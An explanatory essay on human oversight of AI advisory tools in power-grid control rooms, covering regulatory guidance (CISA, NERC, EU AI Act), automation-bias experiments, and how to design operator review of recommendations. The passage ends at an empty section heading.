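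Naming the operator as the responsible party can be unjust. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an automated system's behaviour on a human who had only limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

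One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The plant had conventional automation and no AI, but the case is relevant to AI because the operators were in charge of a system whose state they could not properly see.

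The coupler example could easily go the same way. The operator clicks "accept", but the tool's network model includes a line that is out of service, and the neighbouring lines overload. The log shows that the operator approved the action, but probably not that a manager had scheduled one person to review forty recommendations an hour.

Supporters of the advisory role can reply that this objection applies to sham control, and that the operator should have real control instead. I think this reply is correct but limited, and it commits them to a lot.

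To have real control, a reviewer needs time to check the AI's recommendations, information from outside the tool, and permission to refuse without being penalised for lost savings. If a company can't provide these, it would be more honest to call the system automatic and hold its designers and managers accountable.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight they require. Green also argues that the policies cause harm by giving false comfort and making faulty algorithms easier to adopt. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

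Green's evidence comes largely from settings such as courts and welfare offices, which differ from control rooms. A grid operator has a simulator and often sees the result of a switching action within minutes, whereas a judge may never learn whether a risk score was right. Operators may therefore be better reviewers than Green implies. But that is an untested guess, and his demand for evidence before deployment also applies to control rooms.

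### What CISA and NERC advise

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies tell owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". This is weaker than a ban, since their examples include AI inside local controllers, where nobody could approve each output. For AI that changes control logic, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and other points where a person can intervene. For more passive tools, they suggest putting recommendations through the company's existing change-management process.

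CISA gives safety and latency as its reasons for keeping AI in an advisory role. On latency, it explains elsewhere that AI may miss the strict timing that some equipment requires. That is a good reason to use a conventional controller, but not to add a person, who is usually slower than the software. The safety reason is better because, as CISA points out, problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them.

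CISA is firmer about large language models, which it believes "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It is concerned that AI can produce plausible but false information. ERCOT's suggestion that language models might one day recommend disconnecting customers is a borderline case. The operator would formally make the decision, but false information could still reach that operator, which CISA says could lead to unsafe operating conditions.

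All of this is voluntary. CISA's disclaimer makes clear that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duties.

NERC, which develops and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. Unlike NERC's standards, the white paper does not bind utilities. One of those standards requires certified people in the real-time operating positions of transmission control rooms. This gives regulators a qualified person to hold accountable, but it doesn't require that person to approve everything the software does.

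### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone beyond advice. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the risk, the context and how autonomous the system is. As appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

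- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to mention, despite contrary evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state.

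Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each action, so an autonomous controller that an operator can monitor, override and stop could comply. The legislators did require approval elsewhere in Article 14, where two people must generally confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The article is therefore weak support for the claim that EU law keeps AI in an advisory role.

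The stop button also fits a power grid awkwardly. Stopping an advisory tool is easy, but the grid keeps running and operators still have to deal with the overload, which may be difficult. "Safe state" can therefore sensibly refer only to the AI system.

No control room has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. According to the recitals, the date moved because of late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and a provider may keep selling units of the same unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even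 if their design has not changed.

### Whether advice counts as a safety component

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI intended as a *safety component* in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of electricity, gas, water and heating. It does not list railways, air traffic or chemical plants. AI in trains and aircraft can be high-risk through a separate route for regulated products, but Article 14's human oversight requirements do not apply to it directly and must be introduced through the rules for each sector.

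The European Parliament and Council also revised the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance or optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

An AI system can be classified as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so a provider can't escape the high-risk category simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. A provider can't escape it by splitting a tool into harmless-looking modules either, because the Commission would assess the combined system.

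According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the drafts treat a system as high-risk only if the organisation using it is also a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at a national grid operator and exempt at a small local one.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists the Commission's draft examples, several of which resemble the tools that control rooms use.

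| AI system | High-risk in the draft? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the description |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It enriches the operator's decision-making |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage so that operators can switch loads | No | It is one precaution among several and does not act by itself |
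| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | It has no direct link to harm |
| Recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes | A failure could leave a coming collapse undetected |

These examples are hard to reconcile. The two anomaly detectors could be the same software with different descriptions. The bridge system and the outage warning both only detect a danger, yet the Commission classifies them differently. The Commission concedes that a malfunction in the imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and cause problems with the electricity supply. That fits poorly with the revised law, under which AI qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission published its drafts in May 2026, two months before legislators adopted the new wording, so a final version may well treat some of these cases differently.

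The tool that recommends opening the coupler most resembles the outage warning, and under the current drafts it would probably be exempt. A lawyer could still argue that it isn't, because it is meant to prevent an overload and supports decisions about how load is distributed.

If an advisory tool is exempt from high-risk classification, Article 14 does not require its provider to help operators notice automation bias, even though the article treats this bias as a particular concern in systems that give recommendations. Connecting the same tool directly to the switch would make a high-risk classification, and the oversight duties that come with it, much more likely. A company that keeps its AI advisory may therefore have no duty under Article 14 to ensure that its operators can review the advice properly.

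## Whether operators catch wrong recommendations

If the law often doesn't require companies to help their operators review AI advice, how well operators review it unaided matters a lot. The calculations so far used invented figures, assuming that operators stop 72% or 80% of the wrong recommendations they deal with. Experiments have measured this rate, mostly with students at simulated controls. The results vary widely, probably partly because participants were doing different things when the wrong advice arrived.

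### Following, missing and refusing

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following bad advice. In the coupler example, the operator opens the coupler although the outage schedule shows that a neighbouring line is out of service. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, live measurements show the line's loading climbing steadily from 17:00, but nobody looks at them because no recommendation has appeared. Requiring approval gives the operator a chance to avoid only commission errors.

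*Complacency* means watching automation less closely because it has seemed reliable. By the time a recommendation is wrong, the operator has already stopped checking the measurements.

Operators can also reject good advice. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, call inappropriate reliance *misuse* and the rejection of a capable tool *disuse*. Psychologists also speak of *algorithm aversion*. Disuse gets less attention than misuse, perhaps because an operator who ignores a sound recommendation and uses a more expensive remedy rarely causes an accident that has to be reported.

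### Eighty students and a fallible aid

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reports the classic experiment, which tested conventional automation, not AI. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

The participants were 80 undergraduates, not pilots. Each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The other half had only the map and the gauges. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

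Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

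Only one aided participant resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six, even though the evidence against each instruction was on the same screen. The gap between 41% and 3% reflects attention more than skill, because Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button.

The bottom two rows are easy to overlook. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), for instance, reported the 65%, the 41% and the 3%, but not that the aided group did better overall. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events than students without it and, by subtraction, about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The students wanted the aid, and they were right to if all mistakes were equally bad. They would have been better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than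 about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event.

The students followed most of the aid's bad instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. The aid announced 94% of events, and their average guess was about 81%. Their stated opinions therefore don't suggest that they trusted it too much. Warning operators that "the AI can make mistakes" tells them something they probably already believe.

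### Why bad advice gets through

Skitka used written scenarios to try to find out whether the students in the simulator had looked at the gauges and discounted them or had not looked. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they did not favor the computer, and they mostly chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to check.

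That conclusion is plausible, though operators in a busy control room don't have both sources put in front of them, as readers of a written question do. If it's right, operators who approve bad advice mostly haven't seen the evidence against it, so getting them to look at that evidence would help more than persuading them to be more sceptical.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. An operator who can accept a switching plan with one click, but would need ten minutes to work out another, faces a similar temptation to accept a wrong plan, with more at stake.

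Checking is harder to justify when past recommendations have been reliable. Suppose each check takes six minutes, the time allowed earlier for running the simulator and phoning the substation. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an operator who checks them all needs an average of five hours to find each error. If 0.1% are wrong, the average is 100 hours. An operator who gradually checks less is responding fairly reasonably to experience, so complacency is hard to treat as a simple lapse of discipline.

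Complacency may also sustain itself. In Skitka's table of correlations, participants who estimated that the aid gave more bad instructions also followed fewer bad instructions (correlation −0.44), although the report's text describes the opposite relationship. One explanation is that wary people make fewer mistakes. Another is that people who never check the aid don't learn how often it is wrong, so they have no reason to start checking.

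The effect of workload is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure as mixed and possibly dependent on the task, and says it is unsettled whether factors such as inexperience and mental load have a consistent effect. Busy people presumably check less, but automation doesn't necessarily free up the attention needed for checking. Skitka's aided students found the work just as hard as the unaided students did, and were no better at following the target with the joystick.

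### When people refuse good advice

The same influences can also produce disuse. At Swissgrid, operators hardly used the Optimizer in its advisory form, partly because it took too much time. Ignoring the tool was easier than using it, unlike in the annotation experiment, where the easy option was to accept the suggestion. To predict which error to expect, designers could start by asking what happens if a tired operator does as little as possible.

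A tool's past reliability can also raise or lower users' trust in it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of it later. They also discuss *alert fatigue*, in which medical staff disregard alerts after receiving too many. A control-room tool that performs badly in its first week may therefore have trouble regaining its users' trust, however much its developers improve it.

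Rejecting good advice can be a more common error than following bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing an AI system's advice. In both samples, they rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

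These rates are far below Skitka's 65%, but the tasks were different. Skitka's students were busy with a joystick when an instruction appeared. The participants in the newer experiment had already answered and had to decide whether to change their answer. Answering first may protect people from bad advice but also make them less willing to accept good advice. This is a guess, because neither experiment isolated the effect of answering first. If it's right, TenneT's operators, who study the congestion before they open the GridOptions alternatives, should be less prone to commission errors than someone who receives a single instruction. The newer experiment did not measure omission errors.

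### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Experiments with AI in control rooms are scarcer. One of the larger ones used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the design, and *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares the groups' performance.

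The 92 volunteers, whose average age was 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process. The researchers split them into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and alarms without priorities. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI support on top of both. The AI detected faults early, showed the operator their possible consequences, and listed recovery steps in a shorter form than the standard procedure and adapted to the plant's current state.

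Comparing the third and fourth groups shows what the AI added. Each group had 21 participants in the final analysis, and each participant dealt with three faults.

| Fault | What the operator had to do | Difference with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | Adjust the nitrogen flow by hand | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Switch to a slow-starting backup and regulate a pump | Faster and more accurate, with better outcomes for the plant |
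| Cooling fails, with a flood of alarms | Keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes | More alarms acknowledged; little other difference |

The AI helped most in the two simpler cases. The share of participants who failed to control the fault did not differ significantly in any of the three cases, although with 21 people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable. Prioritising the alarms did reduce failures during the alarm flood, based on a comparison of the first and second groups. A company whose operators struggle with too many alarms might therefore benefit from prioritising them before buying an AI adviser.

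All three scenarios involved plant faults, and the advice was correct in each. The experiment resembles the 88 ordinary events in Skitka's study, where following the aid was right. It provides decent evidence that good advice speeds up novices, but it doesn't measure how often they would catch bad advice.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 participants in the same kind of simulated plant, with and without the AI. They report better performance and lower workload with the AI. In the abstract, they also report increased *situational awareness*, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. In the introduction, however, they warn that the system could reduce awareness and encourage over-reliance.

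They measured awareness by asking participants to rate their own and by questioning them about the situation. The two measures may differ, because clear instructions can make people feel well informed about a plant they have stopped watching. If awareness does fall, some of the gain in speed may come with a reduced ability to notice when the AI is wrong.

### One thousand recommendations

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If the operator rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, the operator catches 12 errors, misses eight and rejects 49 right recommendations.

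Judged only by the number of cases handled correctly, the operator makes results worse. Accepting every recommendation would be correct in 980 of the 1,000 cases. This operator is correct in 943, accepting 931 good recommendations and rejecting 12 bad ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 2024 meta-analysis, which set human-AI pairs against the better of the human or the AI working alone. Wang and Baiocchi cite it among work on how people and algorithms can combine poorly. Its results are out of date for particular systems, because the AI tools in those experiments are older than the ones control rooms would buy today, but the comparison is still useful. It is also a demanding test, because a pair can fail it even when the person catches most of the AI's errors, as in this example.

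But on a power grid, a needless refusal usually does less harm than a wrong action, and a count of cases ignores this difference. By the earlier rule, which weighs the two harms, this operator's review is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong action is more than about 4.1 times the benefit of a good one.

As before, review becomes harder to justify as the tool improves. The table keeps the operator's behaviour the same and changes only the number of errors.

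| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Caught | Let through | Good ones refused | Good ones refused per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | about 50 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | about 50 | 83 |

In the bottom row, almost 99% of the operator's refusals are mistakes. Operators who get any feedback will notice this and start refusing less, so it's optimistic to assume the catch rate stays at 60%. Suppose the tool improves from 20 errors to five, and the operator's catch rate falls from 60% to 20%. The operator then catches one error and misses four. The tool makes a quarter as many errors as before, but the number of wrong actions has only halved, from eight to four.

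This is still an improvement, because even an operator who caught nothing would let through only five errors, compared with eight when the tool was worse and the operator more alert. Complacency can cancel the benefit of a better tool only if the remaining errors are much more harmful than those the developers removed. That could happen on a grid, since developers will tend to fix common, well-understood errors first and leave the ones that occur in rare storms.

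A company that wants to replace the assumed 60% catch rate with its own figure needs to test operators on many wrong recommendations. If it plants 20 in an exercise and operators catch 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is about 36% to 81%. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points either way takes roughly 92 planted errors. However, operators who see that many errors in a short time will become more suspicious than they are in normal work, so the exercise will overstate their usual catch rate.

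### What changes over months of use

Most experiments test people who are new to the tool, so they reveal little about operators who may use it for years. Skitka's eight flights, for example, took a little over an hour in total. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 considered the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the tool.

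They propose splitting the effect of a tool into parts. The *immediate effect* is the change in outcomes when a person gets advice for the first time. The *habituation effect* is the further change that comes from having had advice on every earlier decision as well. Together they make up the *global effect*, the difference between always having the tool and never having it:

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

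As an invented example, suppose that a new tool raises the share of overloads that operators resolve well by six percentage points in the first week, but habituation shrinks that gain to two points after a year. A one-week trial would overstate the tool's later benefit. A trial that measured only the later gain wouldn't show that the tool had once done better and that its makers might recover some of the loss.

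Wang and Baiocchi also define a *skilling effect*, the change in performance when a habituated person loses the tool, which matters for manual backup.

A common study design gives the same person advice on some randomly chosen cases and not on others. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the results, because using the tool on some cases changes how the person handles the rest. They propose having some people always use the tool, others never use it, and others start or stop at staggered dates. A company with several control rooms could do something similar by introducing a tool in one room at a time, though with so few rooms it could detect only large effects.

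Wang and Baiocchi's paper is about methods, so it doesn't settle how habituation affects people's use of the tool. It models three possibilities: people may rely on the tool more and more, tire of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. Control room managers would hope for the third, which is also the one that needs feedback on past errors. The framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same during the trial. A vendor that updates its model every few months could undo some of the learning, because the new version may make mistakes in different situations.

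### Whether explanations help

An AI's explanation of its recommendation can help operators catch more errors only if the explanation looks different when the recommendation is wrong.

For the same 20 wrong and 980 right recommendations, the tool might write a fluent paragraph to justify each one. If the operator doubts the paragraph in 10% of the wrong cases and 5% of the right ones, and acts on these doubts, the operator will catch two errors and refuse 49 good recommendations.

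Suppose instead that the tool lists the lines it assumes are in service, and the operator compares the list with the outage schedule. If 14 of the 20 errors come from an out-of-date network model, the operator can catch all 14 but would miss the other six. If the schedule is wrong for 1% of the good recommendations, the operator also refuses about ten of them. The list is much less engaging than the paragraph, but the operator can spot errors in it, and checking it takes less effort than recalculating the flows.

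These numbers are made up. The experimental evidence on explanations is thin. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies of explainable AI that found automation bias and four that did not. So explanations don't reliably eliminate the bias, but this count can't show whether it would have been worse without them. The AI in the formaldehyde plant experiment told operators what a fault could lead to, but it also gave them other support, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

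Skitka's written scenarios offer some indirect support for explanations like the list of lines, because people chose sensibly when they saw the conflicting evidence and knew how reliable each source was. A well-written justification might have the opposite effect if operators read it instead of checking the recommendation.

### From students to trained crews

The same survey suggests it matters a lot that professional operators know their system and will have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. Five of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. One task was to judge whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. So Skitka's 65% is probably too pessimistic for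 a grid operator with an hour to think.

Trials with airline pilots give reason to doubt that operators will reliably catch wrong recommendations. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them that the aircraft had five indicators of an engine fire besides the warning message. When a false fire message appeared, virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. They already knew the right procedure, so more instruction in it would probably not have helped.

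In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested pilots of highly automated aircraft. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the fact, so it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A manager who asks operators whether they checked a recommendation may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

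Control rooms usually have several people on shift, and a colleague might catch what one operator misses. Skitka tested this with 144 more students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the people working alone. Putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference, and neither did training people that they must verify. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. This group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, which suggests that a workable check needs more than a reminder.

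The result for pairs may not apply to a real control room. The students in each pair were strangers who shared a screen for half an hour. Only the first could press the buttons, and the second also had a sheet of multiplication problems to solve. A senior operator at TenneT who takes over a difficult case looks at it afresh and has the authority to change the plan.

There is very little evidence on power grid operators. Wenskovitch and colleagues tested an AI tool that recommends how to prepare for the loss of a component, but they report on only one pilot participant. They also point out that a grid problem can have several acceptable remedies. This makes it harder to say when an operator was wrong to accept one than in Skitka's study, where a gauge was either in the red zone or not. They score each response by how long it took, how much it changed on the grid and how far the equipment was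 still outside its limits. By that standard, a recommendation can be mediocre without being wrong, so operators may well accept many mediocre ones without anyone counting an error.

Trained operators also see errors far less often than the students did. Skitka's aided group encountered 12 failures in about an hour. An operator who reviews 40 recommendations a shift from a tool that is wrong 0.1% of the time will see one error every 25 shifts on average. Expertise should raise the share of errors that operators catch and rarity should lower it, but these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

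## How to structure the validation of a recommendation

Reminders to verify made no difference to students in Skitka's study, so a review procedure has to specify which evidence the operator compares and in what order. These comparisons should reveal the most likely errors while the operator still has time to choose another action.

The 107% example illustrates such a procedure. Suppose again that the tool predicts a loading of 92% after the coupler opens, but that its network model still includes the neighbouring line that a crew took out of service at noon.

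### Data first, then physics

The easiest check is to compare the tool's inputs with sources that the tool doesn't use. The operator, or preferably a small program, compares the lines that the tool assumes are in service with the outage schedule, checks the age of the measurements, and compares the forecast with the live trend. In the example, the recommendation fails this check immediately because the schedule lists the neighbouring line as out. The check catches stale or missing data, but it can't catch an outage that nobody entered in the schedule or a faulty meter whose readings look normal.

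The next check is to test the action in a simulator that calculates the flows from the physics of the grid. The simulator needs its own data as well as its own method, so the run should start from the control room's latest estimate of the grid's state. Suppose the AI tool's file wrongly lists the neighbouring line as in service. If the simulator loads its network from that file, it will also give 92%, and the operator will become more confident in a wrong answer. With that line removed, the simulator shows that the same switching leaves the first line at 96% and pushes another to 111%.

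A physical simulation catches errors in the tool's shortcuts, such as a fast approximation that is inaccurate for this layout, or a percentage that a language model made up. It doesn't show when equipment behaves differently from its model, such as when a switch sticks halfway.

*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a version of this separation at RTE, the French transmission operator. The AI agents leave the calculations to RTE's existing simulator, which runs the load flow, removes components one at a time and returns any violated limits. An expert approves the agents' plan before the work starts and reviews the results. In early tests, an agent completed an N-1 analysis on full-size models of RTE's grid, but its accuracy had yet to be measured. The work concerns grid studies, where an analyst has far more time than an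 operator does.

The arrangement makes the physics independent of the language model, but the agent still chooses which network to load and which cases to run. The software also filters and condenses long results before they reach the agent, and keeps the details available on request. An operator using a similar system would want to check those details for the lines near the coupler, because a line at 99% could exceed its limit if the forecast is slightly off.

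### From limits to a decision

Software can compare simulated flows with thousands of operating limits faster and more reliably than a person can. This check catches a remedy that solves one problem but causes another. For example, a remedy might keep loading at 92% with everything in service but let it reach 118% after the loss of one component, or it might cause low voltage at the edge of the region. The check misses any limit that nobody has written down, and it gives false reassurance if the database still holds the rating a line had before it was damaged.

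The operator then needs to see alternatives, including doing nothing, and a range for the forecast. Waiting for better information may be reasonable if the loading at 18:00 could be anywhere from 96% to 112%, but probably isn't if the range is 105% to 109%. By comparing the options, the operator can catch remedies that are unnecessary or needlessly expensive, but not an error that affects every option. A range based on past forecast errors will also be too narrow in weather unlike the past.

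The operator now accepts, changes or refuses the recommendation. A changed recommendation has to go back to the simulator, since nobody has tested the operator's version. Refusing a recommendation doesn't remove the forecast overload, so the screen should keep the problem marked as open until someone chooses another remedy or decides to wait.

Air traffic controllers have more choices than these. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, present a framework for human oversight and apply it to a control centre where AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of conflicts and recommends new flight paths. The controller can:

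- accept the recommendation;
- override it and use their own judgement;
- modify it, for instance by adjusting its parameters;
- ask pilots, supervisors or ground staff to verify it;
- temporarily disable a particular AI function and return to manual procedures;
- escalate the problem to technical support, or log it for later analysis.

Asking for verification would help with the coupler, because a call to the substation could reveal that the neighbouring line is out. The operator could also disable only the switching advice, which depends on the faulty network model, and keep the demand forecast, which doesn't. A screen that offers only "accept" and "refuse" allows neither response. The air traffic example illustrates a planning template, not a working centre, so it gives no evidence about how well controllers use the extra options.

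The operator's decision is the only check that can account for facts no system has recorded, such as a crew standing next to the switch. However, the operator can't catch an error without evidence of it, and this step is the most exposed to automation bias.

### After the switch moves

After the command to open the coupler, the operator should confirm that the switch is open and that the flows changed by about as much as the simulator predicted. Confirming that the switch is open requires a reading of its position, because a record of the command shows only that someone sent it. The operators at Three Mile Island misread a light that showed the command sent to a valve as showing the valve's position. If the simulator predicted that the line's current loading would fall by 12 percentage points and it falls by four, something in the model is wrong, and the operator can close the coupler again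 before 18:00.

This check can catch errors that all the earlier checks missed, but only after the action has taken effect. It also won't show whether the new layout would overload a line after the loss of one component, because the measurements will look fine until that component fails.

The log should record the recommendation, the data and model version behind it, the checks the operator opened, the decision with a short reason, and the measured result. The log doesn't help with the current decision, but reviewers can use it to spot patterns, such as operators refusing eleven recommendations for the same substation in a month. Gaube and colleagues separate this work from real-time review. In their air traffic example, engineers and experienced controllers look across many cases and can have the model retrained. Gaube and colleagues would also log intermediate steps, such as the wind estimates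 behind a predicted flight path, so that an expert can find where the calculation went wrong. Picault and Goubet's software can export a study as a standalone script that another engineer could rerun. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* also recommends tamper-evident logs, which matter most to an operator who may later have to show what was on the screen.

### Counting back from the deadline

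Suppose the review takes ten minutes, coordinating and carrying out the switching takes ten more, and confirming the effect takes five. The operator could then start as late as 17:35 and still finish within the hour available. But if the coupler sticks, the operator needs another remedy, and arranging for producers to shift their output might take 30 minutes. To leave time for that, the review has to start by 17:05. An operator who waits for a new forecast at 17:30 can still open the coupler in time, but will not have time for the second remedy if the coupler sticks.

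Few control rooms could review every recommendation this thoroughly, so the amount of review should depend on how much harm a wrong action could do, whether anyone can undo it, and how much time there is. The table outlines how a grid operator might set the level of review.

| Action | Review | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a little control energy; the next purchase can correct a mistake | People set limits in advance and check a sample afterwards | The software goes ahead |
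| Open a coupler with an hour's notice; someone can close it again | One operator makes all the checks | The request goes to a senior operator while other remedies are still possible |
| Open the same coupler with three minutes' notice | Engineers study the action in advance, software checks the data and limits, and the operator has a veto | The software goes ahead only if every automatic check passes |
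| Disconnect part of a town; nobody can give back the lost hours | Two people check it using different sources | The software does nothing, and conventional relays remain ready to disconnect customers if frequency collapses |

The last column is easy to leave out of a design, and then a programmer's default settles it. Using the same symbols as the earlier rule for whether review is worthwhile, going ahead without an answer does more good than harm when

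(1 − *e*) × *B* > *e* × *L*.

If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, carrying out its unanswered recommendations does more good than harm on average, as long as a wrong action does less than 49 times as much harm as a correct one does good. However, unanswered recommendations pile up when the control room is busy, which tends to be when conditions are unusual and the tool is less reliable. If it is wrong 20% of the time in those periods, the threshold falls from 49 to four. Designers should therefore use the error rate for those periods, if they can estimate it, when deciding whether the system should act on a recommendation that nobody has answered.

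An empty list of recommendations also needs a clear meaning, because it could mean that the grid is fine or that the software stopped an hour ago. Showing the time of the last completed run takes very little work and lets the operator tell the difference.

A second reviewer is worth having when the harm would be severe and permanent and there is time for another look. If each of two people catches 60% of wrong recommendations and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If both look at the same screen, the figure may stay close to 60%; Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone. The second person should therefore consult other evidence, for example by phoning the substation while the first runs the simulator, and should reach a view before hearing the first person's. Responsibility must also be clear. Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with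 two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two. Requiring two signatures also roughly halves the number of recommendations a shift can review.

### Asking for the operator's judgement first

A *judgement-first* interface shows the problem before the recommendation. At 17:00 the operator sees the line, the forecast and the state of the network, and enters a preferred remedy or at least what they think is causing the overload. The tool displays its recommendation, "open the coupler", only after the operator has done this.

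Operators who answer before seeing the AI's recommendation should show less automation bias, because they have to look at the evidence before there is any advice to follow. The results of *What is Human in Judgment?*, where participants answered first, fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Operators who have already committed to a remedy may defend it, so some good recommendations will be rejected. If forming a view first adds three minutes to each of 40 recommendations in a shift, the operator spends two more hours on them. Tired operators may also start typing "wait" every time just to see the recommendation.

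An AI tool may also find a combination of switching actions that no operator would have thought of. Asking the operator for a complete remedy first is then mostly a waste of time. A narrower question from the interface works better, such as which lines near the substation are out of service. Answering takes perhaps 20 seconds, and in the example it would lead the operator straight to the error.

A control room could require full validation, in which operators reach their own conclusion before seeing the tool's answer, for severe actions and for a small random sample of the others. The sample would also give engineers a list of disagreements to investigate, whichever side turns out to be right. They can't get this list from operators who have already seen the tool's answer.

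### Trial runs and planted errors

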